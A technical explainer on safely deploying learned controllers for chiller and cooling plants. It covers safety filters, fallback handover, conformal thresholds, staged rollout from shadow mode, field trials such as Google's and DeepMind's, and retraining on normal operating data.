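Here f is the dynamics model, so f(s, a) is the predicted next state. The filter applies the action closest to the policy's choice that meets this condition. Suppose b is the distance of the supply temperature below a limit of 12 °C, and k is 0.2. At 9 °C, b is 3 K, so the next temperature may be at most 9.6 °C. At 11.5 °C, the next temperature may be at most 11.6 °C, so the plant has to approach the limit more slowly as it gets closer.

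The engineers have to supply a one-step model and a function b for which a permissible action exists in every safe state. If the load jumps while one chiller is running, however, the water may warm up whatever the setpoint until the second chiller starts, so a valid b would have to include the spare cooling capacity. Schoellig and colleagues warn that such functions are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems.

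A *predictive safety filter* looks further ahead. It searches for a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, a_T₋₁ that starts as close as possible to the policy's choice:

minimise ‖a₀ − a_policy‖², subject to

- sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, aᵢ) at every step,
- every state and action within its limits,
- the last state s_T inside a terminal set.

The *terminal set* is a group of states from which a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. For the illustrative plant, it might contain the states with water below 8 °C, both chillers available and a load the conventional controller can handle. The engineers must know this set and the limits, and must have a model that is accurate over the whole horizon.

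*Shielding* is a simpler, related method that suits plants with a proven fallback controller. Before the policy switches off a chiller, the program simulates the conventional controller taking over from the resulting state. If the simulated temperature breaks a limit, the conventional controller acts instead.

In the chiller controller of Luo and colleagues, ten networks predicted each constrained measurement, and the program rejected an action if their mean prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded the limit. With a limit of 7.2 °C, an action with a mean prediction of 7.0 °C passes if the standard deviation is 0.1 °C but fails if it is 0.3 °C. The researchers wrote that the controller satisfies these constraints "if the prediction model is correct".

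*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites a cooling controller that learned first by imitation and then had its actions corrected. The corrections reduced temperature violations far more than penalties in the reward did.

### A filter that shares the model's errors

A filter gives little protection if it uses the model that misled the policy, because it will find nothing wrong with the policy's choice.

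A filter that relies on the straight line through the two throttling tests can accept actions that break a limit. Suppose the return water must stay below 16 °C, and the policy proposes a flow of 40 kg/s with a supply temperature of 12 °C at a load of 1,000 kW. According to the heat balance, the water warms by 6 K and returns at 18 °C. The line predicts that the water cools by 3.3 K and returns at 8.7 °C, so the filter would accept the action. It would also accept any other supply temperature below 19.3 °C at the same flow and load.

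Robust filters tighten the limits to allow for model error, but engineers still have to know how large the error can be. In the validation example, the mean error was 0.3 °C on most of the log but 2.0 °C in normal running. A margin of 0.9 °C would therefore look generous on the commissioning data but fail regularly after handover.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) acknowledges that a learned robot filter can become unreliable when the robot starts outside its training data. In that case, the robot halts if the filter cannot keep the uncertainty below a threshold. Halting a cooling plant would let the building overheat, so a cooling controller has to hand over to a fallback that keeps the plant running.

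The better remedy is a filter based on a different source of knowledge. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) proposes thermodynamic models as a safety layer for data-centre cooling. For the return-temperature limit, the heat balance needs only the flow, load and supply temperature, so a filter that uses it would reject the proposal above without any training data. Engineers would still have to check parameters taken from the winter tests, such as cooling-tower performance.

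### Returning to the fallback controller

In the chiller trials, control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the policy broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action. The policy did sometimes produce no action, because some constraints contradicted each other and left none permissible. Either company could also end the policy's control manually. An operator then had to turn a switch before the policy could resume.

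If the policy runs on a remote server, the local system should also take over when no valid command arrives for, say, two consecutive steps, without waiting for a message. Talib (2025), in *The intelligent loop*, an analysis for the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute, lists power cuts and lost communication among the failures that need a built-in fallback sequence. She also asks whether a plant should be able to run safely, if less efficiently, without the AI. It must be able to if the policy has only 63 hours of ordinary running behind it.

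A careless handover can itself disturb the plant. Say the fallback controller sets a pump's speed as K·e + I, where e is the present error and I the accumulated correction. The pump runs at 70%, the error is 0.5 K and K is 10 percentage points per kelvin. If I still has its old value of 40%, the pump drops to 45% at the moment of the switch. To prevent this, the fallback controller should keep updating its correction while the policy runs:

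I = applied action − K·e.

This gives I = 65%, and the pump stays at 70%. Control engineers call this *bumpless transfer*.

Switching to the fallback controller is easier if the policy chooses only setpoints, because the local loops keep running throughout. The fallback can start from the policy's last setpoint and move gradually to its own. If the policy's last supply temperature setpoint was 10 °C and the fallback's is 7 °C, a 30-minute ramp lowers the setpoint by 0.1 °C a minute. When the water is already close to its temperature limit, the fallback should skip the ramp. Chillers can only be on or off, so those already running should stay on until both the fallback's rules and their minimum running times allow them to stop.

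If a detector score hovers around a single threshold, control could switch between the policy and the fallback controller every five minutes. Such rapid switching can make a plant unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. Two thresholds and a waiting time prevent this. For example, the plant might switch to the fallback controller when the score exceeds 1.5 and return to the policy only after the score has stayed below 1.0 for two hours.

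Two hours is a reasonable starting point for a chiller plant. Luo and colleagues did not allow a chiller to start and stop more than once in that time, and they excluded the first two hours after each handover from their energy comparison. After a limit is broken, the policy should stay off until someone has found the cause.

### Thresholds and the assumption behind them

Engineers often set a detector's threshold by *conformal prediction*, which turns past scores into a limit with a known false-alarm rate. They calculate the score for n calibration cases that the model did not train on, sort the results and take the one at position

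⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new case then exceeds it with a probability of at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The guarantee requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank. If the calibration cases are stress tests in January and the new case is a quiet afternoon in April, they are not exchangeable, and the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed. Even when the assumption holds, the method limits only false alarms, not how many harmful cases pass.

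An *adaptive* version adjusts the threshold during operation. In the form that Cao and Bansal use, each new prediction error changes the working value of α:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ · (α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 10% and λ = 0.05, one miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the margin, and it takes nine successes to undo the change. Without any assumption about the data, the average miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

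(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT), or 19/T with these values.

After one day of five-minute steps, the miss rate could still be 16.6%, and all the misses could fall within the same four hours of a hot afternoon. After a week, the rate is within one percentage point of 10%. These rates are averages, and a building can overheat long before they settle near 10%.

A very wide margin would make the filter reject almost everything, so Cao and Bansal cap the margin at a value calculated from earlier runs. Their guarantee for the capped method again assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the earlier ones.

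### When the detector keeps the policy out

The illustrative plant shows what a threshold from stress tests does in practice. Suppose the tests took place at 85–100% load and between −5 and 8 °C outdoors, and the detector measures the distance to the nearest stress-test row. As before, 5 percentage points of load or 3 °C count as one unit. Held-out stress-test rows give a conformal threshold of 0.5. (All these numbers are invented.)

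| Hour | Load | Outdoor temperature | Distance | Should the policy run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold evening | 60% | 5 °C | 5.0 | Yes |
| Cold night | 50% | 2 °C | 7.0 | Yes |
| Mild morning | 65% | 14 °C | 4.5 | Not yet |
| Hot afternoon | 85% | 22 °C | 4.7 | No |

Every hour at 35–65% load is at least 4 units from the tests, so the detector flags at least 95% of the expected year. The conventional controller therefore runs the plant almost all the time, which keeps it safe, but the policy the owner paid for is hardly ever used.

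No threshold on this score separates the wanted hours from the dangerous ones. Raising the threshold to 5.0 lets the policy run on the cold evening, but also on the hot afternoon, when the towers are closest to their limit and the log has no relevant data. Admitting the whole approved cell requires a threshold of 7.0, which also admits an 85% load at 29 °C.

The fault is in the reference data. If the detector also measures the distance to ordinary rows, the cold evening is close to the data while the hot afternoon is still 4.7 units away, so a threshold of 1.0 can separate them. The audit table must still remain in force, because cold hours at 35–50% load would also be close to the data, although the log contains only one setpoint there.

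Calibration remains difficult because the data include so little normal operation. If the 63 hours came from nine separate days, and each day counts as one case, the lowest false-alarm rate the formula supports is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. A 5% rate would require at least 19 days.

### Auditing a screening tool on a power grid

Another way to deal with the shift is to keep checking a sample of live cases. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) tests this idea on simulated power grids. Grid operators want to know whether losing any single line would overload another. Running a full power-flow calculation for every outage after each control decision takes too long, so operators rank the outages with a quick linear formula and skip the full calculation for those that look harmless.

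The ranking becomes unreliable when a new controller moves the grid into unfamiliar conditions. Manoharan therefore draws a random sample from all outages at each decision and runs the full calculation on the sample. A program starts with the strictest threshold and raises it step by step while the sample shows, with 90% confidence, that at most 15% of the outages below the threshold would overload a line. Every outage above the final threshold gets a full calculation.

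In a test on a 300-node grid, a controller that minimised cost and ignored outages replaced proportional dispatch, which served as the historical operator. The share of dangerous outages rose from 30% to 61%. A second test, on a 1,354-node model of the European grid, also involved a shift that the controller caused.

| Grid and screening method | Skipped outages that would overload a line | Full calculations still needed |
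|---|---|---|
| 300 nodes, threshold from the old controller | 16.6% | 54% |
| 300 nodes, audited threshold | 4.3% | 84% |
| 1,354 nodes, linear formula alone | 33.5% | 1% |
| 1,354 nodes, linear formula with a 10% margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| 1,354 nodes, threshold from past data | 67.1% | About 0% |
| 1,354 nodes, audited threshold | 1.1% | 47% |

On the smaller grid, the audit brought the violation rate back within the 15% budget but saved only 16% of the calculations. On the larger grid it still saved about half, with 47% of the calculations needed, but the paper elsewhere gives 23% for the same grid and budget, so the exact saving is uncertain. Checking only the highest-ranked outages, with the same number of calculations, gave a violation rate of 6.8%, but without an audit nobody would have known how many to check.

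Adaptive conformal prediction did not solve the problem. Under heavy load on the larger grid, every outage in one group caused an overload, but the linear formula predicted no overload for 97% of them. No threshold on the formula's score could exclude these missed outages, and the adaptive method's violation rate stayed near 50%. Weighting the old data would require the density ratio between new and old conditions, which is unknown when a new controller causes the shift.

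The results come from simulations that used a fixed formula as the screening tool and an optimiser as the controller, so the study has not yet shown how the audit works with a learned version of either. The audit limits the share of bad cases among the skipped ones but does not guarantee that any particular outage is safe.

A cooling plant has no equivalent of the full power-flow calculation, which gives the result of an action before anyone commits to it. Engineers can still audit the dynamics model by comparing its predictions with measurements at randomly chosen times while the fallback controller runs. By the formula Manoharan uses for the smallest possible audit, 45 checks without a large error would show with 90% confidence that such errors occur less than 5% of the time. That result applies only to the period the checks came from and to the fallback's actions, so the policy's own choices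 remain untested until it makes them.

### Google's safeguards of 2018 and the evidence since

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, August 2018) describes the best-known set of protections for a cooling controller and how Google moved from AI recommendations to direct AI control. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the selected action to the data centre.

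The AI ran with eight safeguards. It estimated its uncertainty and discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It then checked the chosen action against the operators' constraints, and the local control system checked it again before carrying it out. Software monitored the constraints continuously and moved the system to a neutral state if the AI broke one, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. The cloud and the plant stayed in constant communication, conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could override the AI at any time.

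Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the plant allowed and accepted smaller savings in return. According to Google's own figures, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below after nine months. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that an earlier Google claim of a 40% reduction was criticized for lacking peer review. Researchers also disagree about what kind of controller this was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, whereas Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to it.

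The safeguards are a good example for a new plant to follow, but Google had far more data to support them. Its chart shows training examples growing from about 12 million to more than 80 million between September 2017 and July 2018. An uncertainty estimate based on that much operating data is much more credible than one based on 6,048 rows, most of them from stress tests. The double check and the human override are easier to transfer to a new plant because neither needs training data.

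Nobody appears to have published how often such safeguards intervene. Gamble and Gao give no figure for failovers or overrides. Luo and colleagues explain why their controller lost control but not how often, though they mention that an unexpected loss of control sometimes led them to discover faulty sensor data. They also report that the policy stayed within the measured limits about as well as the conventional controller, which suggests that its filter worked reasonably well in those two buildings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

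Owners should therefore record every intervention, with its time, its trigger and the state of the plant. Interventions affect savings as well as safety. If the policy saves 5% while in control but the fallback controller must take over for 40% of the approved hours, the saving over all approved hours is only about 3%.

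## Handing over control in stages and retraining on normal data

Limits and a fallback controller reduce the harm a bad policy can do, but they don't show whether the policy is better than the conventional controller. To find out, the owner has to let the policy run part of the plant, in stages small enough to reverse, and measure the result. The stages below show how this might look for the illustrative plant. Their thresholds are examples, and nobody appears to have tested any such set on a controller trained mainly on stress tests.

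| Stage | What the policy does | Start when | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records its choices without acting on them | The policy has passed the acceptance checks | 14 days have passed, the mean prediction error was below 0.5 °C on the last seven, and engineers can explain every out-of-bounds request |
| Advice | Recommends a setpoint every few hours, which an operator applies or refuses | Operators can see the recommendation beside its predicted effect | Over 20 applied changes, the average effect has the predicted sign and is within 50% of the predicted size |
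| Narrow control | Sets the supply temperature within 1 °C of the conventional setpoint, in cold weather at 50–65% load | The fallback controller has taken over smoothly in a live test | 20 pairs of days show a saving and no broken limit |
| Wider control | Takes on one more cell of the audit table at a time | The cell has 20 days of data with varied setpoints, and the policy has repeated shadow mode there | The cell has passed its own comparison |

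The last stage takes at least a year, because the mild and warm cells have no data until the weather arrives.

Two published plans use similar stages. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes a security tool for water plants that keeps changing the control system's configuration to confuse attackers. At a new site the tool only observes for 14 days, and it may start making changes once its prediction error has stayed below 0.1 for seven consecutive days. For the next 14 days it makes changes half as often and with twice the usual safety margin. Any violation returns the plant to a fixed configuration, and the tool passes after 5,000 changes without a violation. At the shortest permitted interval of four minutes, 14 days allow 5,040 changes, only 40 more than required. The numerical conditions and the automatic return are worth copying, but 28 days cover only one season.

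The other plan comes from *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on a simulator of the cooling system for Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. Operators would first train the policy and its safety rules in the simulator, then test both on a small physical cooling rig. Next they would run the policy in shadow mode in a real data centre, and finally let it control a non-critical part of the equipment under supervision. The paper reports policies trained in the simulator but no results from the later phases, and it gives no numerical conditions for moving from one phase to the next.

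The benchmark's simulations suggest that results from partial control may understate or overstate the saving from full control. A learned controller that ran only the cooling towers, while conventional rules cooled the servers, raised the towers' average power from 237 to 246 kW. Naug and colleagues attribute this increase to aggressive valve movements under the conventional rules. When learned controllers ran both, the best design lowered the towers' power to 207 kW. With a different learning algorithm, the towers-only arrangement used just 208 kW, but the servers stayed within their intended temperature range only 45% of the time, compared with 77% under conventional control.

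### From shadow mode to advice

Shadow mode is good at finding faults in the connection between the policy and the plant. Engineers can check that every sensor reading arrives on time and in the right units, and count how often the policy requests an action outside its bounds. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their controller's choices with those of the conventional one. Several times, the conventional controller had taken an action that theirs would also have chosen if an unnecessarily strict constraint had not ruled it out.

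In shadow mode, the policy's choices never affect the plant, so the next state always results from the conventional controller's action. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) uses this arrangement on historical records and calls it "advisor mode". At each step, a predictive controller receives the measured state and recommends an action, and the test then moves to the next recorded state regardless of the recommendation. The paper presents the use of real states as the main advantage. However, the controller only predicts the improvement, and the test never observes it.

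A shadow test can miss a small bias. Suppose the policy always requests a supply temperature 0.1 °C above the present one. While the conventional controller holds the water at 7 °C, the policy's logged requests stay at 7.1 °C all day and look harmless. If the policy were in control and the water kept up with each request, the temperature would rise by 1.2 °C an hour until it reached a bound. Shadow mode also can't measure electricity savings, because the metered use reflects only the conventional controller's choices.

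Advice is the first stage in which the policy's choices have real effects. A recommendation every five minutes would overwhelm the operators, so the program should offer one setpoint every few hours and record what the operator did with it, including the reasons for any refusal. A refusal may reveal a constraint that nobody wrote down.

The saving from accepted advice is a biased estimate of the policy's value, because operators are more likely to accept a recommendation when they would have made the same change anyway, or when the day is quiet and little can go wrong. This stage can test whether a setpoint change has the effect the model predicts. To keep that test fair, a program can randomly select which of the acceptable recommendations the operators apply.

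### The Google, DeepMind and Trane trials

The trials by Luo and colleagues remain one of the most detailed public accounts of a learned controller taking over chiller plants, though they are now several years old. One ran from July to November 2021. Google and DeepMind supplied the controller, and Trane, a building management systems provider, supplied the conventional rules and the link to the equipment.

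The project began with less than a year of records from each plant running under fixed rules. Because the rules varied the actions so little, the first models predicted energy use well from the state alone and often made no use of the actions. The researchers found this through sensitivity tests, in which changing an action, such as the number of running chillers, hardly changed the predicted energy use.

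The researchers then wrote down a few dozen relationships that a sound model should reproduce, such as the change in energy use when the chilled-water setpoint moves by 0.5 °F. They combined the results into one score:

score = average over relationships and test cases of |predicted change − expected change| / scale,

where the scale puts temperatures, flows and energy on a comparable footing. This score, rather than the ordinary prediction error, became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve it, they cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs it needed. The ordinary prediction error sometimes rose as a result, and they accepted that.

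Even the improved model failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The researchers therefore discarded the data collected under the fixed rules and trained only on data from the learned controller's operation, although they had about ten times as much of the older data. They suspected that the fixed rules had tied the number of pumps too closely to other variables for any model to separate the effects.

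This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment on Google's server floor, in which a model trained on the controller's own choices was the most expensive of the three. The likely explanation is that the server-floor controller always applied the action it predicted would be best, whereas the chiller controller deliberately explored other actions in 5% of its decisions. Neither study tested this explanation.

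The controller retrained every day on all the data it was using. Each day added only about 300 rows, but the building managers expected it to match the conventional controller within a few weeks. Handwritten rules chose the number of running chillers, because a chiller had to stay on or off for at least two hours and the model's horizon was only 15 minutes.

To measure the saving, the researchers alternated daily between the learned and conventional controllers for three months at each site. They sorted the hours into bands of outdoor temperature and load, and compared the controllers only within the same band. If, for example, the learned controller ran in the cool band for 70% of its hours and the conventional controller for only 40%, a comparison across all hours would mix the effect of the weather with the effect of the controller.

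| Band | Conventional | Policy | Saving | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, low load | 100 kW | 90 kW | 10% | 55% |
| Warm, high load | 200 kW | 190 kW | 5% | 45% |

The overall averages are 160 kW for the conventional controller and 120 kW for the policy, an apparent saving of 25%. Weighting the saving in each band by that band's share of the hours gives 7.8%.

The measured savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, with comparable comfort. Some of the savings came from colder condenser water. The towers used more power to produce it, but the chillers saved more than that. Trane had tuned the conventional rules beforehand, so the savings in an untuned plant might be larger.

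In the trial whose progress Luo and colleagues plotted, the saving grew over time, which they say could reflect more training data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. They ran no *ablations*, which are tests that remove one component at a time, because each version would have had to run long enough to meet a range of weather. It is therefore unknown how much the change of training data contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

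The trials suggest that a policy can start from poor data and still become useful, as long as engineers test its response to actions and let it collect better data under tight limits. But the poor data in these trials came from ordinary running, so they do not show how a policy would recover from a new plant's log full of stress tests, such as runs with throttled pumps.

### How long a comparison has to run

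The alternating design has the advantage that each controller gets every weekday once in a fortnight, since a week has an odd number of days. For each pair of days, engineers calculate the percentage saving after adjusting for weather and load. If these savings vary with a standard deviation σ, the number of pairs needed to detect an average saving δ is about

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ]².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a saving that really exists, which statisticians call 80% *power*. With σ = 8 percentage points and δ = 5 points,

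n = (2.8 × 8 / 5)² ≈ 20 pairs, or 40 days.

A correction for estimating σ from so few pairs adds about two more. Detecting a saving of 2 points would take about 125 pairs, or more than eight months. A two-week trial has seven pairs and can reliably detect only savings of about 8.5 points or more. These figures assume the pairs are independent, so a long spell of unusual weather would raise the number needed.

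Many field trials have been too short by this measure. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reviews 12 field studies with reported savings of 2–50%. Only five lasted more than two weeks, and four lasted less than one week. Eight of the studies compared the new controller with measurements of a conventional one, which the paper describes as less uncertain than using a simulated baseline. Even the best building models often have energy errors of 15% or more, as large as many of the reported savings.

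Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*, developed statistical measures for deciding whether two controllers differ in energy use or comfort when weather and occupancy also change. Another way to account for weather is to test the controllers in identical buildings. Langner, Kovačević and colleagues, in *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control*, compared heating controllers in three such buildings. A developer with several copies of one data hall could do the same, but should swap the controllers halfway through, because even plants with the same design differ in fouling and sensor errors.

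A 40-day comparison gives much weaker evidence about safety, because the policy is in control on only 20 of the days. If none of them has a violation and the days are independent, the 95% upper bound p on the daily violation rate satisfies

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

After 20 days without a violation, the 3/n shortcut gives a 95% upper bound of 15% on the daily violation rate, so the policy could still break a limit on about one day in seven. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 days without a violation. Engineers should therefore also record how close the water temperature came to its limit each day. Twenty days that all stay at least 3 °C below the limit are more reassuring than twenty that come within 0.2 °C of it, although both sets count as zero violations.

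If commissioning at the illustrative plant ends in late January and the first two stages take a month, the cold weather will probably end before the 40 days are over. The engineers would then have to finish the comparison the following winter or stop with a less certain result.

### Field evidence since the chiller trials

The controller in the Darmstadt research factory, which learned in a simulator, did worse on the real heating network than in simulation. Lademann and colleagues report these results for the learned controller and the factory's fixed rules:

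| Measure | Rules, simulated (90 days) | Learned, simulated (90 days) | Rules, real (3 days) | Learned, real (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature | 1.1 K | 0.9 K | 1.1 K | 3.5 K |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

An 18% cost advantage in simulation became a 4% disadvantage on the real network, and the temperature shortfall was about three times as large as under the rules. The researchers controlled the heat demand in the real runs but could not start them from the same storage temperatures. Three days with each controller are too few to tell whether a 4% cost difference is due to chance. The larger temperature shortfall is less likely to be due to chance. Lademann and colleagues conclude that the simulated performance did not fully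 transfer.

In both settings, the learned controller repeatedly switched the heat store between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. This kept the network stable but made little use of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suggest three causes: the controller had no forecasts, its reward gave too little weight to long-term cost, and its discount factor undervalued later rewards. They also warn that operators may not accept a controller that behaves so differently from the one they know. Simulation had already shown that the second unit went unused, so engineers reviewing a policy should check its individual actions as well as its totals. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) published data from the simulated and real experiments, which also cover predictive control and a market-based controller, in *Supplementary Material*.

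Other field results are better. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a controller that Silvestri and others trained on a simple building model calibrated with measurements. In a real building over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68% compared with the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. By contrast, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* reports that a published learning framework was unworkable in a house and had to be changed substantially before it ran stably.

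Some of the largest recent claims come from Phaidra (2026), which sells learned control for liquid-cooled data centres and whose chief executive previously led DeepMind's energy team. The company says that in A/B tests at working facilities, including one of the cloud provider CoreWeave's, its system reduced temperature overshoot during sudden load increases by 75–80% compared with well-tuned PID control. It also says that the effective response delay fell from minutes to under ten seconds.

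Phaidra's announcement gives neither the number of tests nor a measured energy saving. Phaidra's controller reads the servers' power draw and acts before the coolant warms up, while the PID controllers respond only after the temperature changes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra measurement rather than from learning. A conventional controller that also used the power reading would be a fairer comparison.

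### Retraining as normal data arrives

The illustrative plant logs 288 rows a day, so three weeks of normal operation produce as many rows as the whole commissioning log. Adding them raises the share of normal operation in the data from 12.5% to 56%. But while the conventional controller is in charge, the new rows cover new loads and weather but hardly any new setpoints.

Training on a rolling window, a common way to keep a model current, would be a mistake for this plant. With a 90-day window, every stress test would drop out by early May. In the earlier heat-balance example with a load of 1,000 kW, the remaining data might contain only flows of 24 and 40 kg/s. A straight line through those two points predicts a temperature rise of 12.9 K at 12 kg/s, but the true rise is 19.9 K. If a pump failure in summer cut the flow to 12 kg/s, the water would return 7 K warmer than the model predicted.

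Engineers should therefore keep the stress-test rows until newer data show how the plant behaves near that limit. A simple rule is to keep the latest 20 days of data for each cell of the audit table. Normal operation quickly replaces old rows in the common cells but seldom enters the throttled ones, so the test rows stay there until somebody repeats the tests. If the plant changes so much that the rows no longer describe it, for example after a new chiller or pump is installed, engineers should delete them sooner and repeat the test, because otherwise the model has no information about the new limit. As before, the rows should be used to train the dynamics model but not as actions for a policy to imitate.

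After each retraining, the engineers should check the model on a few held-out stress tests as well as on recent ordinary days. A rising error on the stress tests means the model is losing what it learned about the limits.

Updating the policy is also risky. In *Adaptive Policy Regularization for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning in HVAC Control*, Liu, Balaji and colleagues trained policies on records from fixed-rule control, then let them keep learning in a simulated five-zone building. One policy started with TD3+BC, which keeps a policy close to the logged actions, and dropped that restriction when learning in the simulation began. A second method kept the restriction and encouraged exploration only when the estimated rewards were rising. After about a year of simulated operation, the unrestricted policy used 8% less energy than the second method's policy, but its comfort penalty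 was 2.4 times as large. Keeping the restriction after handover is therefore safer, provided it keeps the policy close to sensible actions and not to the test settings.

Retraining a model does not automatically fix the detector that flags its unreliable predictions. In *Adapting neural operators for mechanics decisions under changing operating conditions*, Jha, Enakoutsa and colleagues (2026) simulated flexible magnetic structures and found that their model lost much of its accuracy when stiffness and load moved outside the training range. Adding 16 detailed simulations from the new conditions recovered much of the loss without reducing accuracy in the old range. However, the error estimator, refitted at the same time, still accepted some bad predictions and rejected some good ones. The owner of a cooling plant should therefore recalibrate the detector on held-out days after every retraining,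 and test it separately from the model.

*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed heating and cooling controller that learns continuously on a device in the building. Two of its features would suit a new plant. There is a proven limit on how much any single corrupt reading can influence its forecaster, which matters when nobody reviews the data before training. A separate model estimates what would have happened without the controller and uses no signals from the other learning components, so it is less likely to repeat their errors.

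Continuous learning makes controllers harder to compare, because the policy changes during the comparison. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from a physical experiment that began on 13 February. On 7 March the researchers updated the model and the controller because the heat lamp had not represented the internal heat gains properly. Six days later they updated the controller again so that it would generalise better. Load banks could cause a similar mismatch in a commissioning log. During the 40-day comparison, the engineers should freeze the policy and keep collecting data, then retrain afterwards.

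### Exploring within limits

New setpoints have to enter the data somehow, and the chiller trials offer a model for this. In 95% of decisions, the controller of Luo and colleagues chose the action with the lowest value of μ + σ, where μ is the predicted energy use and σ is the ensemble's standard deviation. In the other 5%, it drew an action at random with

probability proportional to exp[β × (σ − μ)].

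Uncertainty therefore counts against an action in ordinary decisions and in its favour in exploratory ones. If setting A is predicted at 90 ± 2 and setting B at 95 ± 10, the controller ordinarily picks A because its upper estimate is lower (92 against 105), but B is slightly more likely to be chosen in an exploratory decision. The filter for predicted limit violations applies to both kinds of decision.

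If the policy makes a decision every five minutes, exploring on 5% of them means about 14 exploratory actions a day. In the illustrative plant, each would end when the water loop had completed only 22% of its response. The policy there should instead hold one exploratory setpoint for 80 minutes a day and compare it with an ordinary hold of the same length. In the earlier example, measuring the effect of a one-degree change took 64 holds, or 32 days at two holds a day. A three-degree change would take four days, but it carries more risk and is outside the narrow stage's range.

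As in the commissioning tests, a program should choose the time and size of each trial at random and record the change in its own column. The trials should stay within approved cells and run only when a spare chiller is available and the water is well below its limit. Once the model predicts the results accurately, the engineers can widen the range by, say, half a degree and repeat the trials.

### When to return to an earlier stage

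Switching to the fallback controller takes minutes and often needs no human decision. Engineers decide whether to return to an earlier stage, and the return may last for weeks. They should agree in advance on what would justify a return, because it is tempting to explain away a problem once the savings have started. The thresholds here are again illustrative.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The policy breaks a limit or trips an interlock | Shadow mode in every cell until someone has found and corrected the cause |
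| The mean prediction error in an approved cell exceeds 0.5 °C for three days | Shadow mode in that cell |
| Technicians recalibrate a sensor, retune a loop, or clean or replace equipment | Shadow mode for several days, then a new step test of the affected controls |
| A retrained policy's setpoints differ from the old policy's by more than 0.5 °C on average | Shadow mode, then narrow control |
| The fallback controller runs the plant for more than 10% of the approved hours in a week | Narrow control |
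| The last 20 pairs of days show no saving | Conventional control while engineers look for the reason |

Most of these events affect only some conditions, so the policy can often keep running in the other cells. A broken limit is the exception, because the same fault may exist in cells where it has not yet caused trouble.

Some improvements to the plant should also trigger a return to shadow mode. Cleaning a fouled chiller, for example, makes the model's predictions worse, so the policy may run two chillers where one would be enough. A few days of new data may correct the model for the current weather, but the older rows from every other season still describe the chiller as it was before the cleaning.
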